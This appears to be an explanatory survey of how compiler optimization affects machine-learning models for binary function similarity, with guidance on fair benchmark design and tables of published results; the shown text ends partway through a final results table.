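# Robustness of binary analysis models to compiler optimization, obfuscation and adversarial code

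## How compiled code varies and how models read it

Binary analysis is the study of compiled programs without their source code. Analysts use it when a vendor ships only the compiled program, or when they suspect a program is malware. Over the past decade, researchers have trained machine-learning models to do part of this work. The survey *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026) covers 246 papers published since 2015. One piece of source code can become many different machine programs, so any of these models may recognize a function in one form and miss it in another.

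### From source to machine code

A compiler translates source files, written in a language such as C, into instructions for a particular type of processor. A linker then joins the pieces into a finished program, called a binary. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (Haq and Caballero, 2019) lists what can vary when the same source is compiled: the compiler, the target processor and operating system, any deliberate disguising of the code, and the optimization level. This compiler setting controls how much the compiler rewrites the code, from O0 (no rewriting) to O3 (the most), with Os for small size.

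Troccoli, in *CS107, Lecture 25 Optimization*, a set of slides from a Stanford course, has an example short enough to follow all the way through. The function adds up an array and includes a fixed extra amount for each element:

```c
int motion(int foo, int bar, int *arr, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += arr[i] + foo * (bar + 3);
    return sum;
}
```

At O0 the compiler (here GCC, a widely used free one) translates the source almost literally. It copies the four arguments from registers (the processor's few fast storage slots) to the stack (an area of memory for a function's temporary data). `sum` and `i` are also stored there. On every pass through the loop, the program fetches these values again, recomputes `foo * (bar + 3)` and writes the new total back. This is slow, but according to the GCC manual it keeps statements independent, so a programmer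 can stop the program between two of them, change a variable, and get the result they would expect from the source.

At O2 the compiler keeps everything in registers and computes the product once, before the loop begins. It replaces the counter `i` with a pointer that moves along the array until it reaches a precomputed end address. It also adds a check at the top, with its own exit, for when `n` is zero or negative.

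| | O0 | O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the function, without padding | 27 | 17 |
| Instructions in the loop | 15 | 6 |
| Loop instructions that touch memory | 9 | 1 |
| Multiplications | one per pass | one in total |
| Setting `sum` to zero | 7-byte write to the stack | 2-byte exclusive-or of a register with itself |
| Blocks of straight-line code | 4 | 5 |

Both versions return the same number.

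Changing the compiler can alter the code even more. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Godbolt compiled a loop that sums the whole numbers below a given value *v*. GCC produced a loop that handles two numbers per pass, while Clang, another common compiler, replaced the loop with arithmetic equivalent to *v*(*v* − 1)/2. Different source code can also compile to identical instructions, as it did in *Going loopy* (2025) when Godbolt wrote the same summation with explicit pointers, with C++'s range-based loop and with a standard library routine. So even a perfect reader of machine code could not be certain which version the programmer wrote.

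### From machine code back to something readable

Compilation throws away comments and most variable names and type definitions. Function names and debugging data may survive in tables beside the code, but vendors and malware authors often remove these too, which leaves a "stripped" binary.

A disassembler turns the bytes back into instructions and tries to find where each function begins and ends. It can use the jumps between instructions to draw the control-flow graph, in which each block of straight-line code is a node and each possible jump is an arrow. At O0, the graph of `motion` has a setup block, a test, a loop body and an exit. At O2, the whole loop is a single block with an arrow back to itself.

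Other tools translate the instructions into an intermediate representation, a form of code that does not depend on the processor. According to *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a decompiler usually disassembles the binary, lifts it to an intermediate representation, analyzes how control and data flow, guesses at types and at structures such as loops, and prints the result as C-like pseudocode. The output of decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays tends to be faithful to the machine code but unpleasant to read.

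### What the models do

Similarity search takes one function as a query and ranks a pool of others by how likely they are to do the same thing. In decompilation, a language model takes instructions or pseudocode and writes cleaner source code. Kohli and colleagues warn that this code can look flawless but behave slightly differently from the binary. Detection covers malware and known vulnerabilities. In the survey of 246 papers, 37 are mainly about similarity, 12 about decompilation, 41 about detecting malware, 37 about sorting malware into families, and 10 about finding known vulnerabilities.

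The jobs overlap because an analyst can look for a known flaw by using the vulnerable function as the query in a similarity search. In *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) set up such a search with 54 vulnerable functions as queries and about 3.7 million functions from 58 firmware images (the built-in software of devices such as routers) as the pool.

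### What the models read

The simplest input is the raw bytes. In *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?*, Saul, Liu and colleagues (2024) built REFuSe, a small neural network that reads a function's bytes directly. They argue that disassemblers and decompilers make mistakes, which carry over to any model that depends on them. REFuSe matched or beat more elaborate models in several of their tests, which is surprising given how different the bytes of the two `motion` loops are.

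Most models start from disassembled code. *SAFE* (Massarelli, Di Luna and colleagues, 2018) treats a function as a sequence of instructions, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *jTrans* (2022) does the same with a transformer, a newer type of network, and is also trained to predict where jumps lead. Models of this type often replace specific registers and addresses with placeholders, so that the same code doesn't look different just because the compiler chose different registers.

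Graph models take the code's structure as input. Gemini (2017) uses the control-flow graph with some measurements attached to each block, and HermesSim (2024) uses a graph of how the operations inside a function depend on one another. FASER reads an intermediate representation, which removes some of the differences between processors. Trex, a language-style model, first trains on execution traces, which record the values seen while code runs or is emulated.

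The remaining input is pseudocode. Shi and colleagues built DEJINA by taking an existing embedding model for source code and training it further on decompiled functions. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* (2026) presents BSCOUT, which also reads pseudocode but uses it to search for the original C or C++ source function.

The choice of input affects which functions a model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues examined the searches that only one of two models, HermesSim or DEJINA, failed. Inlining, where the compiler copies one function's body into another, was the largest cause for both. But rewritten control flow explained 17 of HermesSim's 44 such failures and only 6 of DEJINA's 31. Four of DEJINA's came from broken decompiler output, which cannot affect HermesSim because it does not use the pseudocode.

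### Comparing two embeddings

Most of the similarity models turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers. During training the model sees pairs of functions that match and pairs that do not, and it adjusts itself until matching functions get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists *a* and *b* when one draws them as arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

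The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. Suppose a model gives `motion` the embedding (3, 4) at O0 and (4, 3) at O2. The similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. An unrelated function with the embedding (4, −3) scores 0 against the O0 version. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have tens or hundreds of entries.

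Embedding each function separately makes search fast. Baldoni, Di Luna and colleagues (2018) explain in *Unsupervised Features Extraction for Binary Similarity Using Graph Embedding Neural Networks* that the embeddings of a large collection can be computed in advance, so each later search needs only fast arithmetic. Some models take two functions together and output a score. They have to run again for every pair, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of candidates.

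Some function always ranks first, even if nothing in the pool matches, so somebody has to check the candidates. Three experts working with Shi and colleagues inspected more than 10,000 functions over more than 300 hours to label the true matches in the team's firmware collection.

### Scoring a model

Recall@1 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) recur as measures in this literature. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which a true match comes first. MRR gives partial credit when the first true match ranks lower. Each search scores one divided by the rank of its first true match, and MRR is the average of these scores.

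If three searches rank their true matches 1st, 2nd and 10th, recall@1 is 1/3, or 0.33, because only one search ranked its match first. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53. Some papers report MRR@10, which scores any match below tenth place as zero.

AUC (area under the curve) is calculated from pairs instead of searches. It is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the matching pairs score 0.9 and 0.6 and the non-matching pairs score 0.7 and 0.2, the matching pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so AUC is 0.75.

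A model with a high AUC can still rank many wrong candidates above the true match when the pool is large. With an AUC of 0.99 and 10,000 wrong candidates, about 100 will outscore the true match on average. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for similarity models, reports both AUC and recall@1 for the same tests. When processor, compiler and optimization level could all vary, Gemini had an AUC of 0.90 but a recall@1 of 0.47. Recall@1 is more useful to anyone who plans to search a large pool, provided the pool size is reported with it.

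### Why models have to guess

Under the standard definition, two programs are equivalent if they give identical outputs for every input. *EquiBench* (2025) uses this definition to test language models on code. Checking whether two functions are equivalent would be better than estimating how alike they look, but no program can decide equivalence in general.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any two functions behave identically. For any program P and input x, let function A run P on x, discard the result and return 0, and let function B return 0 immediately. A and B behave identically exactly when P finishes on x, because otherwise A never returns. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes on a given input, which is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, so no such checker can exist.

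Particular cases can still be checked. Haq and Caballero note that equivalence checks are practical for small pieces of code, though they take a lot of computation. A search over millions of functions needs a faster method, so models rely on cues. In `motion`, some good cues are present at both optimization levels: the constant 3, a single multiplication instruction, and the four-byte step through the array.

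Other functions are harder to recognize after optimization. Another of Troccoli's examples calls two library routines, one for a square root and one for the length of a string, always on fixed values. At O0 it has 43 instructions, including both calls. At O2 the compiler computes the results in advance, leaving three instructions. The O2 code contains a constant, 1701, that appears nowhere in the source, and neither of the calls, so a model that had learned to recognize the function by its calls could not do so here.

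### What robustness means

Haq and Caballero define the robustness of a similarity method as the set of transformations under which it still detects similarity. This definition covers only whether a model matches altered copies of a function. A model must also tell different functions apart, since one that gave every function the same embedding would match every altered copy.

The two demands conflict. Replacing constants with placeholders makes a model insensitive to changes in those constants, but it also makes `motion` indistinguishable from a function that adds 5 where `motion` adds 3. How much two functions can differ and still count as similar also depends on the task. *jTrans* treats a function and its patched version as similar, which helps when tracing where code came from but produces false alarms when searching for an unfixed flaw.

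The meaning of a robustness claim also depends on the kind of alteration, and Fan and colleagues distinguish three. Recompiled versions are built from the same source code with a different compiler or optimization level, or for a different processor. Obfuscated versions also come from the same source, but a tool has deliberately made the code harder to follow. Independently written versions share only the task, which different programmers solved separately.

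A model that handles one kind of code variation well may not handle the others. In Fan and colleagues' tests, HermesSim had an AUC of 0.99 on recompiled code with all settings varied and 1.00 on obfuscated code, but only 0.70 on independently written code, where the much older SAFE led with 0.86. The results on independently written code are the least reliable, because the functions are programming-contest entries that count as equivalent if they passed the contest's tests, even though they might differ on other inputs. HermesSim also had only 2,322 functions to train on there, compared with about 1.25 million for recompiled code, so some of its drop may come from having too few examples.

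## Building a fair robustness test

To test a similarity model's robustness, the tester chooses projects, compiles each one in several ways, labels the true matches, splits training from test data, removes duplicates, sets the function pool and chooses a score. A mistake at any of these seven steps can raise the model's score without making the model better.

For a long time it was hard to tell how much of a published score came from the model. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) tried to find out in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* by running ten approaches on the same data. Only 12 of the 61 systems in Haq and Caballero's survey had released their code, so Marcelli and colleagues had to rebuild much of the code. Many recent models were about equally accurate, although their papers had claimed improvements. The test was easy by today's standards,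 with seven projects, no inlining, and 100 wrong candidates for each true match.

In 2024 Saul and colleagues listed six faults in the field's data sets and built a benchmark, REFuSE-Bench, to avoid them:

- One program's functions appear in both the training and the test data.
- Copies of one function, in different programs, appear on both sides.
- Papers do not state how they decide which functions match.
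- Testers switch off ordinary compiler optimizations.
- The data sets are small and contain almost no Windows programs.
- The search relies on information that an analyst would not have, such as a short list of candidates that is certain to include the right one.

### Choose the projects

Compiling a project many times adds binaries but no new source code. Marcelli and colleagues compiled seven projects into 5,489 binaries with 26.8 million functions. BinKit, another data set, has 243,128 binaries from only 51 packages. A model can learn the habits of so few programmers and appear to have learned about code in general. Two warning signs are a paper that gives the number of binaries or functions but not projects, and a data set dominated by one project. Shi and colleagues mention a data set in which 57.6% of the functions come from a single program, Z3.

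The two largest recent datasets are broad in different ways. REFuSE-Bench, by Saul and colleagues, has 807,133 Windows binaries in 17 configurations, compiled from C and C++ code in 165,706 GitHub repositories. BinAtlas, by Shi and colleagues, has 12,453 binaries in 320 configurations, but they come from 20 projects, eight of which are for testing. REFuSE-Bench is therefore better for testing models on unfamiliar programs, and BinAtlas for testing them on changes of compiler settings. Neither was designed around independently written code, which the EXHIB benchmark of Fan and colleagues includes.

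### Compile the variants

BinAtlas has 320 configurations, which cover every combination of five optimization levels, two compilers in two versions each, four processor families in 32-bit and 64-bit form, and inlining on or off. Many earlier test sets had inlining off, which makes matching easier.

A test that changes one setting at a time is much easier than one that changes them all. Marcelli and colleagues tested Catalog1, a method with no learned parts that reduces a function's bytes to a short signature, so that similar bytes give similar signatures. Its AUC was 0.99 when only the compiler version changed and 0.92 when only the optimization level did, but 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when everything could change. A high score with one changed setting is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what code does, because byte matching can also score highly.

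The wrong candidates should be chosen as carefully as the true match. If the true match is compiled for the same processor as the query and the wrong candidates are not, a model can reject them by their instruction set alone. Marcelli and colleagues found that papers chose their pairs by inconsistent rules, some of which made the task much easier. For their own tests, Marcelli and colleagues required the wrong candidates to meet the same conditions as the true match.

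It also helps to inspect the finished binaries, as Shi and colleagues did for processor and optimization level, because a project's build script can override the tester's settings. Two supposed variants may then be the same build, which makes them trivial for the model to match.

### Label the true matches

A compiler can record which source function each piece of machine code came from. Testers use this debugging data to label matches, then strip it from the binaries. Shi and colleagues counted two functions as a match if they had the same name and position in the source. Names alone are unreliable because nearly every C program has a function called `main`.

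Saul and colleagues measured how much the rule matters by scoring their REFuSe model on one data set under four rules:

| Two functions match if they have | MRR |
|---|---|
| the same name, parameter types and project | 0.088 |
| the same name and project | 0.130 |
| the same name and parameter types, in any project | 0.615 |
| the same name, in any project | 0.731 |

The test compared three labeling rules and changed nothing else. The strictest rule counts a function copied into another project as a wrong answer. The loosest wrongly accepts any `main` as a match for any other. The main results use the third rule, which resembles the labeling used for the baseline models but has the same problem with `main`. An MRR is hard to interpret unless the paper states its labeling rule, and MRRs from two papers are comparable only if both use the same rule.

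Firmware usually comes without debugging data, so experts labeled BinAres, the firmware collection of Shi and colleagues, by hand. They checked functions that shared a query's name and the top 100 results from each model, and found 1,442 matches for the 54 vulnerable functions. They would have missed any match that had lost its name and was not in any model's top 100, so measured recall on BinAres may be somewhat too high.

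### Split training from test data

Splitting functions at random between the training and test sets puts most projects in both. The model can then learn a project's data types and coding habits in training and use them in the test. Each project should go entirely into one set, with every compiled version of its functions. A paper's results are open to doubt if it splits functions at random or does not list the projects in each set.

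The size of the effect depends on the task. *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025), a paper on decompilation models, cites a finding that a split which ignores projects inflates results for predicting variable names by 200–300%. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from re-evaluating the data set of Callee, a model that predicts where indirect calls lead. Separating the packages and removing duplicate functions lowered F1 (a score that combines the share of true cases found with the share of answers that are right) from 94.6% to 90.92%. Variable names depend heavily on a project's conventions, which probably explains much of the difference.

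The split also has to account for data that a model's developers used earlier. In one REFuSE-Bench test, models match functions across versions of seven common libraries. jTrans's training data already contained Linux versions of four of those libraries.

For malware, splitting the data by date makes the test even stricter. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, studied classifiers that read a program's bytes as a grayscale image and name its malware family. On the MOTIF dataset, accuracy was 45.4% with random splits and 20.6% when the training samples were all older than the test samples. Accuracy fell both because the later malware was new to the model and because the share of test images with a near-copy in the training data dropped from about 18% to 2.3%.

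### Remove duplicates

Splitting by project can still leave copies of a function on both sides of the split, because programmers paste functions from one project into another and compilers add the same library routines to almost every program. One small security routine occurs in more than 783,000 of the 807,133 binaries that Saul and colleagues compiled. They restricted any function that occurs in more than half of the binaries to one side of the split, and they removed functions with identical bytes within each side. They acknowledge that this threshold is generous. A routine that occurs in 40% of the binaries could still be on both sides, which might help a model that reads raw bytes, such as their own.

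Testers often miss duplicates because they compare files rather than the images given to the model. Larson and Leach audited ten data sets of malware images. In one, 50.6% of the test images had a copy or near-copy in the training data. The creators of another had removed every repeated file, yet 14.9% of its test images were identical, pixel for pixel, to a training image. Two Android apps, for instance, may differ only in signing certificate and version number, so the files differ but the code and the image do not. After Larson and Leach removed the near-copies and retrained a standard image classifier, its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of seven data sets and did not clearly change on the other two, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

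The safest way to find duplicates is to compare the inputs that the model receives, because two functions with different bytes can become the same input if the model replaces addresses with placeholders. Liu and colleagues catch many such pairs by comparing only the names of the instructions in each function. Copies on GitHub are often older versions or contain small edits, so Dramko and colleagues group repositories with similar text and keep one from each group. They also split the data by project, but that split alone could leave a lightly edited copy of a training project in the test set.

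A tester can detect this kind of leakage without retraining by scoring the test items that have a near-copy in the training data separately from the rest. When Larson and Leach did this, in every data set the classifier was right on at least 94% of the images with near-copies. On MOTIF, it did about 33 points worse on the other images, even after they adjusted for the mix of malware families.

### Set the function pool

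A larger pool has more wrong functions that might outrank the true match. Suppose each wrong function does so with probability *p*, independently of the others. AUC is then 1 − *p*. In a pool of *n* functions, one of them the true match, the search succeeds only if all *n* − 1 wrong functions rank lower:

recall@1 = (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If each wrong function independently has a probability *p* = 0.001 of outranking the true one, AUC is 0.999 regardless of pool size, but recall@1 falls as the pool grows. In a pool of 100, recall@1 is 0.999^99, or about 0.91. In a pool of 10,000, it is 0.999^9,999, or about 0.00005, because ten wrong functions outrank the true one on average.

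Real scores fall more slowly because some queries are much harder than others. The same problem arises in recommender systems, which rank products or films for a user. *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) treats the true item's rank in a random sample as binomial, as in the calculation above, but *p* depends on the item's rank in the full catalog, so each query has its own *p*.

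Now suppose that *p* is zero for 90% of queries and 0.01 for the other 10%. The average is still 0.001, so AUC is 0.999 again. But the 90% of queries with *p* = 0 succeed in any pool, so recall@1 never falls below 0.90. The table compares both calculations with Saul and colleagues' measurements of jTrans on BinaryCorp, a set of Linux programs from the original jTrans paper.

| Pool size | Recall@1, all queries equally hard | Recall@1, 10% hard queries | Recall@1, jTrans |
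|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.900 | 0.625 |

jTrans falls between the two, as one would expect if its queries range from easy to very hard. Nobody could have predicted its score at 10,000 from its score at 100, or from an AUC. A small pool can also mislead about which of two models is better. As *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) explains, the top few places in a small sample correspond to places much further down the full ranking. The model that wins in the sample may not be the one that puts more true matches at the very top of the full list.

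Saul and colleagues report that a pool of 100 functions can inflate a model's measured performance by 53% on their test of common libraries. The figure fits their results for jTrans, whose recall@1 was 0.762 in a pool of 100 and 0.498 in a pool of 5,000. Even the smallest library in that test has 217 functions, so a pool of 100 is too small to represent a search of a whole library.

Shi and colleagues found that MRR falls fastest as the pool grows to about 20,000, then keeps falling more slowly. Most studies stop at 10,000. On binaries with inlining, they compared pools of 10,000 and 100,000:

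| Model | MRR, pool of 10,000 | MRR, pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DEJINA | 0.872 | 0.805 |
| HermesSim | 0.843 | 0.779 |
| GMN, a graph model | 0.494 | 0.343 |
| Gemini | 0.163 | 0.113 |
| SAFE | 0.051 | 0.030 |

The weaker models lost a larger share of their scores, so small pools also make the gap between models look narrower than it is in practice.

The number of true matches in the pool also matters. Shi and colleagues included one true match per query, compiled with settings that differed from the query's in the way they wanted to test. Saul and colleagues used REFuSe to search whole data sets, in which a query may have many true matches. MRR counts only the first true match, so a model can score well by finding the version whose settings are closest to the query's. This kind of search is realistic but is a weak test of whether the model can match O0 code to O3 code.

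### Choose the score

An AUC reported on its own can be misleading. In the hardest test by Marcelli and colleagues, Zeek, an early neural model, had an AUC of 0.84 and GMN had 0.86, but with only 100 wrong candidates per query, Zeek's recall@1 was 0.13 and GMN's was 0.45.

Recall@1 and MRR assume that each query has at least one match. In firmware, a query may have dozens of matches or none, and the analyst doesn't know which. For their search of BinAres, Shi and colleagues therefore measured precision (the share of returned functions that were right), recall and F1. They tried both returning a fixed number of results and returning everything above a similarity threshold.

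F1 was highest with 25 results per query, at 51.6% for HermesSim and 50.1% for DEJINA. But the median query had 23 matches, so returning 25 results happened to suit this data set. Using a threshold instead gave a lower F1, at most 40.2% for HermesSim and 44.6% for DEJINA, even though the researchers picked the best threshold for each model after seeing the results. An analyst would have to choose one in advance.

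A correctly matched function may not contain the flaw. The researchers inspected 500 confirmed matches, and 280 of them (56%) were vulnerable. The rest could be patched copies or versions that predate the flaw. They also inspected 500 highly ranked functions that did not come from the same source, and only one had a similar vulnerability. Counting every matched function as a vulnerability would therefore overstate a paper's results considerably.

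### What the stricter tests found

On REFuSE-Bench, the raw-byte model REFuSe did best on four of five data sets. The table compares its MRR with the best score from any other method Saul and colleagues ran. Where they could give only a range, the table shows the lower end.

| Data set | REFuSe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblage (Windows programs from GitHub) | 0.611 | 0.475 (jTrans, further trained) |
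| MOTIF (Windows malware) | 0.678 | 0.613 (graph network, retrained) |
| Common Libraries (Windows) | 0.684 | 0.677 (jTrans, further trained) |
| Dataset-1 of Marcelli and colleagues (Linux) | 0.676 | 0.279 (BSim, not a neural model) |
| BinaryCorp (Linux) | 0.468 | 0.693 (jTrans) |

The comparison with jTrans is uneven, mostly to REFuSe's disadvantage. jTrans ranked at most 10,000 functions per query, while REFuSe searched each entire data set, including all 4.79 million functions of BinaryCorp. However, REFuSe trained on about 83 million functions from Assemblage, while jTrans received further training on only 25 million. More Assemblage data may not have helped every competing model, since the graph network trained on Assemblage from scratch and still reached only 0.267 on that data set.

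These results are good evidence that elaborate inputs do not guarantee a better search, but weaker evidence that searching on raw bytes still works when compiler settings change. The common libraries were all built with the same compiler, with optimization off. On MOTIF, any function from the same malware family counted as a match. The settings do vary widely in the data of Marcelli and colleagues, but there REFuSe could match a function to the most similar of many versions.

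Shi and colleagues found that combining two models can improve results. Their method ranks functions that both models return ahead of functions that only one returns, and orders each group by average rank. On BinAres, HermesSim and DEJINA together reached an F1 of 58.5% with 25 results per query, against 51.6% for HermesSim alone. This is a gain of 6.9 percentage points, which the study reports as a relative improvement of 13.4%. The pair also beat the better single model with 10 results (46.2% against 42.7%) and with 50 (53.4% against 45.7%), so the gain doesn't depend on using 25 results.

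The pairs that gained most combined models with similar accuracy that read different kinds of input. Pairing HermesSim with the much weaker CLAP, which reads instructions, lowered MRR by 6.0 points. Every three-model combination tested did worse than the pair it started from.

### Checklist for reading a robustness claim

- How many projects are in the test data, and does one of them dominate?
- Which compiler settings differ between a query and its true match? Do the wrong candidates meet the same conditions?
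- Was inlining on?
- What rule decides that two functions match?
- Are whole projects on one side of the split, including any that the model trained on earlier?
- Did the testers look for copies in the model's input, or only among files?
- How large is the pool, how many true matches does it hold, and are there scores for more than one size?
- Does the paper give recall@1 or MRR as well as AUC?
- How well does a simple byte-matching method do on the same test?

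## Testing a model across compiler optimization levels

An optimization level enables a set of compiler passes that rewrite the code in different ways. The drop in a model's score between two levels depends on which passes ran and what the model takes as input.

### What each pass changes

| Pass | What the compiler does | What changes for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | Keeps values in registers instead of on the stack | Loads and stores disappear; register names and stack offsets change |
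| Instruction selection | Swaps slow instructions for faster equivalents | Instruction names and constants change |
| Loop unrolling | Repeats the loop body so that the loop needs fewer passes | The function gets longer, and its blocks no longer pair up one to one |
| Vectorization | Processes several array elements with one instruction | Unusual instructions appear, often with a second loop for leftover elements |
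| Block merging | Replaces a branch with straight-line code | Blocks and arrows disappear from the control-flow graph |
| Tail calls | Replaces a call at the end of a function with a jump | The disassembler may misjudge where the function ends |

Replacing register names with placeholders hides a change of register from a model, but not the missing loads and stores. Numbers are harder to handle, because the same number can be a stack position in one instruction and an ordinary constant in the next. Liu, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Tokens* that addresses, stack offsets and constants made up 45.7% and 40.9% of all operands (the values that instructions act on) in two data sets. Raw numbers change from build to build, but replacing them all with a single placeholder hides whether two instructions use the same variable. The paper's add-on, NumAnchor, gives an existing model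 each number's role and roughly where it points. It raised recall@1 by up to 35.0% in searches with 10,000 candidates.

Instruction selection can remove features that simple models count. In one example from *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* (Ren, Ho and colleagues, 2021), the compiler turns a division by 255 into a multiplication. In another, it replaces a call to the library's string-copying routine with a short run of writes to memory.

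The control-flow graph changed most among the structures that Ren and colleagues measured. Loop unrolling and block merging both alter it, and compiling some `switch` statements into a binary search adds branches. When they built Coreutils (a collection of standard Unix commands) with GCC at O0 and O3, they could match only 37% of the graph's edges between the two versions. Vectorization matters more to models that read pseudocode. It caused four of the 31 failures that Shi and colleagues found only in DEJINA, and none of the 44 they found only in HermesSim.

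About 10% of the functions in Coreutils use tail calls at O3, and a disassembler that treats the final jump as a jump within the same function will pass the wrong code to the model. Inlining also changes what a function contains. *N2NMatcher* (2026) reports that only 39.9% of functions keep an exact counterpart when the same compiler builds a program at two optimization levels.

### Hard pairs and easy pairs

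Ren and colleagues used BinHunt, a tool that looks for code blocks with provably equivalent effects, to measure how much binaries differ between optimization levels. On its difference scale of 0 to 1, two unrelated programs, Coreutils and OpenSSL, scored 0.79 when compared with each other.

| Pair | libquantum (a benchmark program), LLVM | Coreutils, GCC |
|---|---|---|
| O0 and O1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
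| O0 and O2 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| O0 and O3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| O1 and O3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| O2 and O3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| O0 and Os | not listed | 0.59 |

Most of the difference between optimization levels appears from O0 to O1, when the compiler stops translating the source literally. O2 and O3 share most of their passes, so they produce similar code. O0 and O3 are usually the hardest pair, but for Coreutils, Os code differed more from O0 code than O3 code did.

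Scores from learned models follow the same pattern. *jTrans* and *CLAP* (2024) report recall@1 with a pool of 10,000 for six pairs of optimization levels on BinaryCorp-3M, a smaller version of BinaryCorp. Of the models in the table below, Asm2Vec learns from random walks through a function's control-flow graph, and PalmTree learns from sequences of instructions.

| Model | O0, O3 | O0, Os | O1, Os | O1, O3 | O2, Os | O2, O3 | Mean |
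|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.132 |
| SAFE | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.221 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.575 | 0.246 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.426 | 0.589 | 0.302 |
| PalmTree | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.420 | 0.609 | 0.302 |
| Trex | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.422 | 0.388 | 0.436 | 0.665 | 0.345 |
| jTrans | 0.376 | 0.443 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.585 | 0.661 | 0.539 |
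| CLAP | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.836 |

Trex and jTrans perform equally well when matching O2 code against O3, but jTrans finds five times as many matches as Trex when matching O0 against O3. A test that used only the easy O2 and O3 pair would have missed this difference. Trex's mean of 0.345 also obscures its failure on more than nine in ten of the hardest searches.

Both papers give jTrans's mean as 0.571, but the six scores average 0.539, as in the table. CLAP's lead is therefore 29.7 points, not the 26.5 its paper reports. CLAP had no further training on BinaryCorp, but its original training data may include some of the test functions. It was trained on Ubuntu packages, and BinaryCorp comes from Arch Linux; the two distributions package much of the same software.

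A small pool also makes the gap between pairs of optimization levels harder to see. With 32 functions in the pool, *jTrans* reports 0.913 for O0 against O3 and 0.974 for O2 against O3. With 10,000, the same pairs score 0.376 and 0.661.

Newer models still show a spread across optimization levels, but a smaller one. In *Pretraining on Call Graphs*, Valenzuela and Kinder (2026) tested jTrans and CLAP with 1,999 candidates per query. They then added a graph network that also takes in the embeddings of the functions each function calls.

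| Model | Overall recall@1 | Worst pair of levels | Best pair of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 0.579 | 0.341 | 0.864 |
| jTrans with call graph | 0.817 | 0.732 | 0.912 |
| CLAP | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.884 |
| CLAP with call graph | 0.867 | 0.802 | 0.933 |

The call graph helped most where the original model was weakest. Valenzuela and Kinder also trained a simple classifier to predict a function's optimization level from its embedding. Its F1 score was 0.743 with jTrans's embeddings and 0.295 with CLAP's. jTrans's embeddings evidently contain a lot of information about how the compiler built a function, which may be why jTrans's scores vary more between levels.

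How much the hard pairs matter depends on the application. Shi and colleagues say that O0 and O1 are rare in practice, so they ran their test of all settings with and without those levels. With inlining off, excluding O0 and O1 raised GMN's recall@1 from 0.450 to 0.597, but HermesSim's only from 0.885 to 0.893. For a weak model, the choice of optimization levels can change the result more than a better design would.

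### When the query's level is missing from the repository

In practice, an analyst may have a collection of known functions, but not compiled at the optimization level used for the unknown program. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in this situation. They randomly split 1,730 functions from 13 popular C projects into two halves. They trained the models on one half, along with most of the projects used by Marcelli and colleagues, and drew the queries from the other half.

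In the easy version of the test, GCC compiled the queries and the repository at the same level. In the hard version, each query had a random level, and the repository held the same function at every level except that one.

| Model | Recall@1, same settings | Recall@1, level missing | Recall@10, level missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| HermesSim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Trex | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
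| jTrans | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| GMN | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| GGSNN, a graph model | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Zeek | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The scores for matching settings are weak evidence of the models' ability, because each query had a copy of itself in the repository. The drop is still striking, because the repository held only a few thousand functions and both halves came from the same 13 projects, which should have made the test easier.

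Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Sauger and colleagues define a hit in terms of one relevant function per query, although the repository held several versions of it. If only one version counted, a model that ranked another version first would lose recall@1 but hardly any recall@10. Recall@10 is therefore safer to compare, and it also reflects what an analyst willing to check ten candidates would find. Because the query's optimization level was random, neither column shows which levels caused the failures.

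### The best recent results

The table collects recall@1 across optimization levels from four studies. The last column gives the best model in each test.

| Test | Pool | jTrans | CLAP | HermesSim | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLAP* (BinaryCorp-3M) | 10,000 | 0.539 | 0.836 | not tested | CLAP, 0.836 |
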